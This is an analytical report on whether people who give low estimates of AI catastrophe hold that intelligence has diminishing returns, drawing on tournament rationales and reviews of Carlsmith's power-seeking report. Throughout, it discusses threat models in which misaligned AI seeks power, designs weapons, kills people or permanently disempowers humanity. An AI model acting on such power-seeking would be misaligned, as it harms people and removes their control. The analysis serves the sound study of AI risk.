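# Beliefs about diminishing returns to intelligence among people who give low estimates of AI catastrophe

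## What the claim says and how it differs from other reasons for a low estimate

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a defined size by a defined date, such as human extinction before 2100. In online debate it is usually called p(doom). Estimates from AI researchers, economists, philosophers and professional forecasters differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Here, a low estimator is someone whose figure is about 1% or less, and a high estimator is someone whose figure is about 10% or more, though some studies use different cutoffs. Many of the low figures come from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions resolved within two years.

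People who fear an AI catastrophe usually expect that a machine will think far better than any human and will therefore get its way. Someone can accept that such a machine will exist but doubt that its intelligence would let it get its way. Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent can achieve for each further gain in its ability to think. The limited-returns claim is that these returns become small beyond roughly human level, because of chaos, irreducible uncertainty or scarce data. Whether low estimators believe this claim is a separate question from whether it is true, and even if it is true, it might not justify a low estimate.

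### What written reasons can reveal

The evidence about belief comes mostly from rationales, the written reasons a forecaster gives for a probability, and these do carry information. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) ran text-analysis software over rationales from a decade of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The more accurate forecasters made more comparisons with past cases and engaged more with opposing views. But the questions in those tournaments closed within weeks or, at most, a little over a year, and every forecaster got a score. Nobody will score a forecast about 2100 in time for the score to matter to the forecaster. Even for ordinary forecasts, *Tell Me Why* (2025) notes that no known mechanism gives people an incentive to explain their beliefs.

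An older worry is that people don't know why they believe things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. Karvetski and colleagues cite that work when they call after-the-fact reports of one's reasoning "highly imperfect gauges". Writing a rationale alongside the forecast reduces this problem, since the forecaster has less time to misremember, but doesn't remove it. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, for example, the commentator Richard Hanania describes having a nagging suspicion for years that the predictions of doom were wrong, and only afterwards finding an argument that explained it.

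A forecaster who never mentions chaos may reject the argument that it limits the returns to intelligence, may take that argument for granted, or may have stopped writing once "this won't happen before 2100" seemed reason enough. So a count of rationales that state the limited-returns claim probably understates how many people would agree with it if asked, though it could also overstate how many rely on it.

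### Three strands

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania calls the neglect of diminishing returns the biggest problem with the case for doom, while professing low confidence in the whole essay. Hanania argues that returns can diminish because a problem is too easy or too hard. Nobody needs to be a genius to understand that 5 × 5 = 25. Asked how the United States could bring democracy to China, a person with an IQ of 120 will give a more sensible answer than a person with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. The limited-returns claim is almost entirely about hard problems, and its defenders give different explanations of what makes them hard.

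Chaos is the most exact of these. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so prediction fails after a certain time. Weather simulations, for example, do well for a few days, but Heninger and Johnson explain in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Greater intelligence cannot recover details that the instruments didn't measure. Heninger and Johnson still see a possible use for intelligence here, because the statistics of a simple chaotic system can remain predictable when its exact path isn't, and a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them.

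Irreducible uncertainty is the forecast error that remains however well the available information is used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, in a passage that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in a 2026 post on Noahpinion. They argue that some error is unavoidable and that human forecasters are already close to the minimum. Hardly anyone would dispute the first claim, but the case for diminishing returns also depends on the second, which needs its own evidence.

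Another obstacle is scarce data. A commenter on Understanding AI gives the example of a new rocket. A million AIs running at a hundred times human speed could design it much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. This obstacle differs in kind from the other two because it mostly causes delay. An agent can wait for the test results, but no amount of waiting would let it forecast the weather on a given day next year.

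Heylighen (2026) gives the most complete recent statement of the claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, joining all three strands. Heylighen grants that more computing power greatly improves performance at proving theorems, coding and chess, but argues that the behaviour of societies, markets, ecosystems and the weather is intrinsically uncertain, and that reliable information for predicting it is limited. AI systems have already absorbed most of what people have written, and new knowledge has to come from instruments, robots and humans at work in the world.

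One of Heylighen's examples shows how these arguments overlap. Heylighen says crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because data about people's feelings and circumstances is missing. Someone else could attribute the same failure to chaos or randomness. The distinction matters when judging whether the claim is true, because more sensors would help a great deal with missing data but very little with chaos.

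In its 2026 form, the claim is compatible with AI that is smarter than people. Smith opens the post with an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and treats it as obvious that machines smarter than people already exist. Smith then asks why so little else has changed, and considers diminishing returns as one possible explanation, along with institutional friction. Smith doesn't endorse the diminishing-returns explanation, and adds that even if it is true, AI could transform production because machines, unlike people, can be copied.

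### Two curves

The limited-returns claim is about how much greater intelligence improves results in the world, a relationship this report calls the returns curve. Much of the writing on "diminishing returns" and AI is instead about the improvement curve, which relates computing power and research effort to intelligence. The steepness of the improvement curve determines whether AI can make itself smarter quickly. An argument that one curve flattens does not show that the other does.

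The computer scientist Ed Felten uses chess to make an argument about the improvement curve. In January 2018 he pointed out on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that chess programs had gained Elo points along a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power had grown exponentially, at about 60% a year. (Elo is the standard rating of playing strength; a player 100 points ahead should beat the other 64% of the time.) If designing better machines works like chess, a machine's rate of self-improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time T would then grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

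Chess also shows why this doesn't establish anything about the returns to intelligence. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997, as Grace notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Although their progress was slow and steady, they still surpassed every human player, and the gap in skill is large enough to decide games.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest critique of rapid self-improvement in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Good ideas get harder to find, as in drug research, where a billion dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process, so speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's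 steps makes the algorithm at most ten times faster. Physical limits constrain improvement, and exponential growth in hardware has brought at best linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence. These arguments all concern how intelligent machines will become.

Thorstad touches on the returns to intelligence twice. Thorstad demands that believers explain why an agent several orders of magnitude smarter than a human should have "godlike powers", and also argues that a machine's wish to cause an existential catastrophe is not enough, because someone has to show that it could. Even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon, Thorstad notes, would likely fall far short of such a catastrophe. These points concern who bears the burden of proof and give no independent reason to think the returns are small.

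The improvement curve is still an open question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates whether AI could improve its own software fast enough for progress to become self-reinforcing, and the conditions for this held in 49% of its simulations. An intelligence explosion would not refute the limited-returns claim. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes even an optimal reasoner as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". A person can consistently expect an intelligence explosion and expect it to change less than people fear. It is also consistent to think that progress might be slow but that each step might still add a great deal of power.

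Economists have begun to model the returns to intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists do about labour or land. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds a model on this idea. Research consists of many tasks, and machines perform a share γ of them. A parameter θ, always negative, measures how badly the slowest tasks hold up the rest. A 1% gain in machine intelligence then speeds up progress by s%, where s is the fraction of the research budget that goes to machines. That fraction is never more than one, and it shrinks as the machines get smarter, so returns diminish.

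How far they diminish depends on γ. Let the machines' intelligence go to infinity, with the budget and wages fixed, and Jones's growth formula gives a finite speed-up over a laboratory without machines:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{(\theta-1)/\theta}$$

With θ = −1, infinite intelligence makes research four times as fast if machines do half the tasks, and a hundred times as fast if they do 90% of them. People who give low and high estimates of AI catastrophe could both accept this model and disagree only about which tasks machines will never be able to do.

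### Neighbouring reasons for a low estimate

Many people give low estimates for reasons unrelated to returns to intelligence. A forecaster may think that superhuman AI would be almost unstoppable but that nobody will build it this century. Another may expect governments to regulate AI in time, which is, if anything, more plausible if everyone thinks the technology is powerful.

Some people give a low estimate because they think AI lacks a motive to cause harm, often in the same text as the claim about limited returns. Heylighen spends most of the paper arguing that language models have no drives of their own, no urge to survive or dominate, and so no reason to harm anyone, and adds diminishing returns as a further reason for a low estimate. Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right.

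A reason more similar to the claim about diminishing returns is that people are dispersed. Some live on remote islands or in isolated settlements, and a plan to kill everyone would have to reach them all. This reason also concerns what a capable machine could achieve, but the obstacle is geography. Its strength depends on how the question defines catastrophe, because dispersal is a serious obstacle to extinction but almost none to the death of a tenth of humanity.

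Grace separates several such points that other writers merge. One gap in the case for doom, which Grace calls "headroom", is that some tasks, such as those involving chaotic systems, leave little room for improvement above human level. This is all or much of the limited-returns claim. Another gap is that intelligence may matter less than money, allies, social standing and the trust of others. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This second gap also concerns the power of intelligence, but it does not depend on chaos, irreducible uncertainty or scarce data. Grace separately lists the uncertain speed of intelligence growth and the likelihood that few goals make taking over the world worthwhile.

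Hanania's essay on science fiction lists eight reasons why the predictions of doom might be wrong, each sufficient by itself, and assigns each a probability. Massive diminishing returns to intelligence gets 25%, stagnation in AI research gets 35%, and easy alignment (the task of giving AI the goals its makers intend) gets 30%. If the eight are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 88%, which leaves a 12% chance of doom. Without diminishing returns, the chance of doom would be about 16%, so the claim lowers it by four percentage points. To get from 16% down to 1% by this claim alone, Hanania would have to be about 94% sure of it. The reasons overlap, and Hanania admits that the probabilities are made up. Still, it is a little odd that someone who states the limited-returns claim so plainly arrives at 12%, which is a high estimate, even if Hanania expects further arguments to bring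 it down.

### Three grades of statement

Real rationales are rarely as tidy as Hanania's list. Many are only a sentence or two long, and a reader who wants to find the limited-returns claim can read it into nearly all of them. To limit this bias, all the counts in the following sections use three grades to sort the rationales.

A statement counts as explicit if it says that extra intelligence would help little, for at least one of the three reasons. An invented example is "However clever the system is, human affairs are too unpredictable for it to plan a takeover, so being smarter than us wouldn't help it much." The statement has to connect the obstacle to the value of intelligence. A remark that the future is uncertain does not count on its own, because forecasters say that about all kinds of questions, often as a reason to *raise* a very low estimate.

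A partial statement contains one piece of the claim without the general conclusion. An example is "To make a new pathogen the AI would still need months of laboratory experiments." Someone who writes this might hold the whole claim, or might think that biology research is slow but that a superintelligence would easily outmaneuver everyone in politics.

A statement is adjacent if it gives a different obstacle to a capable and hostile AI, such as "No plan could reach every last village in the Amazon." Grace's point about money and allies is also adjacent. Rationales get no grade if they rest only on AI arriving late, lacking a motive or being regulated in time, because they don't address what such an AI could do if it existed and tried.

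## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: what the teams wrote

A large collection of rationales comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The Institute wanted to know whether people who disagree about the gravest risks could persuade each other, so it recruited 169 people to forecast nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and had them write down their reasons.

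The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with the Institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but they must have been swapped, because the same post has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the rest on biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement.

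The tournament had four stages. Forecasters worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the final stage, they read what another team had written. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments, and the Institute offered prizes for good ones. These rationales are an improvement on most collections of written reasons, but prizes for persuasion reward the arguments most likely to convince colleagues, which may not be the ones that convinced the writers.

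Paying forecasters for accuracy was harder, because the field has what *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had called "slow accuracy feedback". The Institute scored forecasts up to 2030 against what happened. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, but were scored only on the prediction. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' views also make accurate forecasts themselves.

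The forecasters who did best at this gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were in this group. Hadshar is rightly cautious about this result. The superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

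### The forecasts

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. These are the median estimates that Hadshar reports:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
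| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The median superforecaster is therefore a low estimator on extinction but is slightly above the 1% line on catastrophe. The median AI expert is a high estimator only on catastrophe. Estimates this small can also change a lot with the wording of the question. A commenter under Hadshar's post points to a companion survey of the public, in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one of the Institute's phrasings and 1 in 15 million with another.

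Superforecasters may have given lower estimates than AI experts partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive later, but most of the gap remained when the Institute tested this in a survey after the tournament. The survey asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour in general, or that transforms the world as much as that would. Under this assumption, the estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who took the survey, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

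However, the survey question asked for the probability of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to be the cause. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause by 2100 as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same figures as in the survey. Hadshar treats the survey answers as estimates of AI risk, and respondents may well have understood the question that way, but anyone who took the wording literally might have thought AGI added nothing to the risk.

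Even on Hadshar's reading, the sixfold gap can't be attributed to the limited-returns claim. AGI, as defined here, is roughly as capable as people, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the tournament had no question about superintelligence. A superforecaster who said 1% might have doubted that AI would far exceed human ability, or that it would want to hurt anyone.

The Institute also asked people to assume "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as AI that brings a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. Someone who gave a low estimate because they think intelligence gives little power should raise it more when told to assume this growth than when told only that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1% in both cases. This is weak evidence that a belief in diminishing returns was not their main reason, since such growth could come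 from copying ordinary workers cheaply rather than from superior thinking, and 1% is a very round number.

The other answer still assumes AGI by 2070 but moves the deadline from 2100 to 2200. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3% and the experts' from 6% to 7%, so the experts' estimate went from six times the superforecasters' to just over twice. This fits a belief that AI is limited by scarce data, which mainly causes delay, better than a belief that it is limited by chaos. It fits equally well with the view that AI will keep improving slowly long after it first matches people.

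### Grading the rationales

Hadshar quotes rationales from nine teams, numbered 336 to 344, and sorts them by argument. Many are about whether advanced AI will arrive in time, whether it would have a motive, or whether governments would regulate it. These get no grade under the rules set out earlier. The rest are about what a hostile AI could do.

The teams raised logistics most often. Team 339 called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people perhaps the most common argument against extinction, and said it would hold even if superintelligent AI existed and was already killing people. The team wrote about the resources needed to track everyone down, rather than arguing, as a believer in diminishing returns to intelligence might have, that superintelligence is less useful than it sounds. Team 341 made a similar point about the scale of the killing, and applied it to the 10% threshold as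 well.

Six of the nine teams mentioned isolated or dispersed populations. Team 344 counted two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Either group alone would exceed the 5,000 survivors below which the question counted humanity as extinct. Team 342 wrote that humanity would outlast even the worst bioweapon if a single tribe cut itself off completely. Team 343 compared remote villagers to raccoons, which people don't exterminate because raccoons pose no threat. This argument is partly about motive, since it assumes the AI would have no reason to kill the villagers.

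Some teams expected people to fight back. Team 336 imagined an AI trying to gain control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories, and listed armed forces that might attack it, including those of the United States, Russia, Israel and Pakistan. Team 342 noted that AI could also help defenders, for example by making it easier to develop countermeasures to a bioweapon. These serious obstacles to a takeover come from having opponents, and would exist even if the world were perfectly predictable and data were unlimited.

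Only team 343 came close to claiming that intelligence has limited returns, in its rationale on the catastrophe question. The team listed ways an AI might kill a tenth of humanity and added doubts in brackets. An AI might design deadly proteins, but the team found it unclear how anyone would make them, whether they could do more than existing proteins, and how an attacker would produce enough of them. It wrote that a new pathogen would require "significant knowledge generation - which is separate from intelligence" and many laboratory experiments. It also doubted that an actor "of any intelligence" could design, build and deploy a biological weapon on that scale, especially without the cooperation of its targets.

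This is the scarce-data argument, and the phrase "of any intelligence" brings it close to the general claim. But the team was discussing particular weapons and drew no general conclusion, so this counts as a partial statement of the claim, though a generous grader could call it explicit.

The table gives the highest grade that each team's quoted text earns.

| Team | Highest grade | Obstacles in the quoted text |
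|---|---|---|
| 336 | Adjacent | Armed forces would resist |
| 337 | Adjacent | Logistics, dispersal, human ingenuity |
| 338 | Adjacent | Isolated groups are hard to reach |
| 339 | Adjacent | Resources needed to find everyone |
| 340 | None | Only doubts about when AGI will arrive |
| 341 | Adjacent | Scale of the killing required |
| 342 | Adjacent | Isolated tribes, AI-assisted defence |
| 343 | Partial | New weapons need experiments and manufacturing |
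| 344 | Adjacent | Remote populations, no access to weapons |

In total, there were no explicit statements, one partial and seven adjacent, and one team had no grade. None of the quoted teams mentioned chaos, but two wrote about uncertainty. Team 340 said that scientific breakthroughs are hard to predict, and team 342 said that the whole field of AI forecasting is extremely uncertain. Both were about people's ability to predict how AI will develop, rather than AI's ability to predict the world.

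The more worried members did assert high returns to intelligence. Team 341's rationale describes a self-improving AI with "incredible abilities to outwit humans", and team 338's describes an AGI inventing technologies nobody has yet contemplated. In the quotations, sceptics mostly replied that humanity would be hard to wipe out because there are so many people and some live in the jungle, rather than that outwitting people runs into diminishing returns.

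### How far the count can be trusted

The organisers chose these excerpts and grouped them under their own headings. The full report runs to more than 750 pages, and the count covers only the quotations in Hadshar's post. An argument about unpredictability that fitted none of the headings could easily be missing. The rationales also combine the views of people who disagreed, so they don't show how many members held a given opinion. One participant, quoted in the comments under the post, recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion.

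The wording of the extinction question encouraged answers about logistics. Because 5,000 survivors were enough to prevent "extinction", the quickest way to justify a low number was to say that people on a remote island could survive, without arguing anything further.

The survival of remote populations hardly matters to the catastrophe question, so that question partly tests how much the remoteness argument explains. The experts' median was still 5.6 times the superforecasters' on catastrophe, compared with 7.9 times on extinction. The argument that appears most often in the rationales therefore explains rather little of the disagreement between the two groups, and the superforecasters must have had other reasons for putting catastrophe at 2%. The only partial statement of the limited-returns claim comes from this question, where teams couldn't rely on the remoteness argument. Differently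 worded questions might therefore have drawn out more such statements, though one statement from one team is weak evidence for that.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of argument might have brought out the limited-returns claim if it had been the main point of dispute. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially moved the other. They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming their existing views, and did so more freely the further off an embarrassing score was. They find signs of this among the people most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and who overestimated how worried everyone else was.

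Peter McCluskey took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of the other superforecasters. His *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* criticises the organisers for spreading the discussion over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as when an unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. He writes that discussion reached "drastically diminishing returns" after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Superforecasters were also more likely than experts to keep participating. One optional question about computing power drew 33 superforecasters and only seven experts, and McCluskey suspects that being outnumbered in this way put mild peer pressure on the experts.

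McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about "how powerful AI will be this century". The examples given are mostly of doubts that machines would become very intelligent, rather than doubts about the returns to intelligence. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement that had ended in disappointment. One thought that AI might never understand causality, but softened this view after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect.

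Another of the sceptics' arguments fits the limited-returns claim better. They cited technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. This is a doubt about how much a technology achieves once it works. But they didn't mention chaos, uncertainty or data in making the argument, and it would apply equally to other new technologies, such as a new kind of engine.

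Damien Laird, another participant, blames the format. Laird could not remember ever having a conversation that changed both people's minds in a comment thread with replies hours or days apart, and had wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind people's forecasts. If Laird is right, the written rationales may be missing the deeper reasons that calls would have uncovered.

### What happened to the forecasts

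By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (this higher total apparently counts each date separately). The Forecasting Research Institute published the results that September in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best group and the worst, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend.

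Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that language models later achieved on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts, respectively. Experts had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters' probabilities averaged 9.7% and experts' averaged 24.6%.

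The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI therefore don't show that they understood technology better in general. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

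The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on these questions is no reason to prefer someone's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100.

The missed forecasts on AI matter to anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress. They matter much less to someone who relied on diminishing returns to intelligence, because the tests measured how well machines think, and mathematics problems come with all the information needed to solve them. The contrast between fast progress on those tests and slow progress in hydrogen plants is only weak evidence for diminishing returns, since the climate questions didn't measure what a smarter designer could have achieved.

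A small piece of evidence suggests that the low estimates didn't rest mainly on slow timelines. In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers. Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly didn't. By then, anyone who had given a low estimate chiefly because they thought AI was hype had at least some reason to reconsider. The forecasters may have had other grounds for confidence, or one impressive model may not have been enough to change their view of the field.

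More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters thought this 1% likely and experts 9%. If he has, both groups will have been wrong again about how soon AI becomes capable. The two questions on economic growth above 15% a year were probably the tournament's best measures of what AI can do with its abilities, but they are imperfect, since McCluskey thinks such growth could happen with something short of AGI.

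## Reviews of Carlsmith's report by scholars and superforecasters

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for his employer, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems are to take power away from humanity permanently by 2070. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament could defend a low figure for extinction by pointing out that some people live in places no attacker would reach. That argument is little help with Carlsmith's question, because AI systems could take power without harming those people. If people who give low estimates doubt that superior intelligence brings power, they might be expected to say so here. Open Philanthropy found twelve reviewers who agreed to publish their answers, and the forecasting company Good Judgment later put almost the same questions to 21 superforecasters.

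### The six premises

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. His figures from April 2021 were:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that makes plans with a fair understanding of how power works: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build it: 80%.
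3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look good enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion: 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic fall in the value of the futures open to humanity: 95%.

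These probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, which makes him a high estimator. He would have had to raise the fifth premise from 40% to 78% to get there by changing it alone, so he had probably become more worried about several premises.

Doubts about what intelligence can achieve bear mainly on the fifth premise. The first four already assume that capable AI exists, has the wrong goals and has started causing serious harm, and the fifth is that it goes on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as obvious. He defines intelligence as abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, rather than success at getting one's way, so the claim that intelligence brings power doesn't follow from the definition. He also points out a weakness in the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate humans supposedly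 control because humans are smarter. Chimpanzees are far smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Some of the doubt could also go into the first premise, which mentions tasks that bring power. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the governance researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested making this explicit by defining the dangerous systems as those able to predict that certain actions would give them lasting power over their users. Carlsmith replied that he had deliberately measured capability against today's world. A system could therefore meet his definition and still gain little power if everyone else's defences had improved too. That possibility lowers the probability of the fifth premise but doesn't affect the first.

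### How much the claim would have to do

If the other five premises keep their original values, Carlsmith's total is the fifth premise multiplied by a constant:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.95 \times p_5 \approx 0.128\,p_5$$

The last column shows how confident someone would have to be in the limited-returns claim to reach each total, assuming that AI cannot disempower humanity if the claim is true and that the fifth premise stays at 40% if it is false.

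| Fifth premise | Total by 2070 | Confidence needed in the limited-returns claim |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 50% |
| 7.8% | 1.0% | 81% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 97.5% |

Someone who otherwise agreed with Carlsmith would therefore have to be about 81% sure of the claim to become a low estimator, and almost certain of it to get near 0.1%. That is a lot of confidence to have in a claim about technology that nobody has built yet, and the calculation rests on assumptions that favor the claim. If limited returns would still leave a 5% chance of disempowerment, because AI systems might win through numbers or because people hand them power, then even complete certainty would lower the total only to 0.64%. Carlsmith's 40% also already includes some allowance for limits on what intelligence can do. If the figure without that allowance were 80%, someone would need to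 be 90% sure of the claim to reach a total of 1%.

The fifth premise applies only in worlds where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and such damage would be evidence against the claim. If it were four times as likely in a world where the claim is false, someone who started out 90% sure of the claim should be only 69% sure when estimating the fifth premise. Part of the claim's effect would then appear as a lower probability for the fourth premise.

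Someone who assigns lower probabilities to the other premises needs less confidence in the claim to reach the same low estimate. If their probabilities for the other five premises multiply to half of Carlsmith's figure, 61% confidence in the claim is enough to bring the total down to 1%.

The row near 0.1% reflects a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute organised in 2023 between a group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12%. If Carlsmith's other numbers are kept, that estimate implies a probability of 0.93% for his fifth premise. But *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Institute's account of the debate, uses a deadline of 2100 and a definition of existential catastrophe that covers extinction and very low self-reported well-being. Carlsmith's deadline is thirty years earlier,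 and he counts only catastrophes from power-seeking AI, though he would count a future in which people live comfortably but have lost all influence. The sceptics' 0.12% shows how small an estimate can get, but the 0.93% can't be taken as their estimate for Carlsmith's fifth premise.

### The twelve reviewers

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists each reviewer's probabilities and key objections. The reviewers include the philosophers David Thorstad, David Wallace, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, and the AI safety workers Nate Soares, Neel Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo. The last column of the table shows grades for their objections, based on the same rules as the grades for the tournament's rationales.

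| Reviewer | Total by 2070 | Fifth premise | Main objection | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.5% | The case that AI would seek power needs more support; doubts permanent disempowerment | None |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Below 0.001% | Far below 1% | The report neglects links with human misuse of AI | None |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 30% | AI will come later; doubts that most goals lead to power-seeking | None |
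| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 20% | Rival AIs and human defences make correction easy | Adjacent |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | 90% | Early warnings will prevent costly failures | None |
| Wallace | 2% | 75% | AI will come later; building it will require understanding its goals | None |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 50% | More hopeful about avoiding costly failures | None |
| Nanda | 9% | 64% | Too little on timelines and on human biases | None |
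| Levinstein | 12% | 50% | Aligned AIs may balance misaligned ones; humans have advantages besides intelligence | Adjacent |
| Lifland | 30% | 80% | The framing understates the danger from having many developers | None |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 95% | AI will come soon, and useful warnings may not | None |
| Soares | Over 77% | 95%, merged with later steps | Civilisation will respond incompetently | None |

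None of the twelve stated the limited-returns claim explicitly or partially, and two made adjacent statements. Of the four low estimators' main objections, only Leopold Aschenbrenner's gets a grade. Most of the grades rest on summaries a few sentences long, which may leave out remarks in the full reviews. The anonymous engineer's faith in early warnings gets no grade because it is about people fixing the problem before a capable AI makes its attempt, though a more generous grader might count it as adjacent.

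The fifth premise doesn't separate the optimists from the pessimists very well either. Tarsney, Wallace and the anonymous engineer all gave lower totals than Carlsmith but thought AI more likely than he did to win once the damage had begun. Wallace's total is low mostly because he gave only a 10% chance that the technology would be possible by 2070. The engineer thought AI would probably never do a trillion dollars of damage, but that if it did, humanity would almost certainly lose.

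Thorstad's 0.5% on the fifth premise is low enough to suggest a strong belief in limited returns, but the summary of his review mentions doubt about permanent disempowerment without giving a reason for it. His 0.1% on the third premise lowered his total more, since it is 400 times smaller than Carlsmith's answer and his fifth is 80 times smaller. Even if Thorstad had considered disempowerment certain at the fifth step, his total would have been only about 0.004%.

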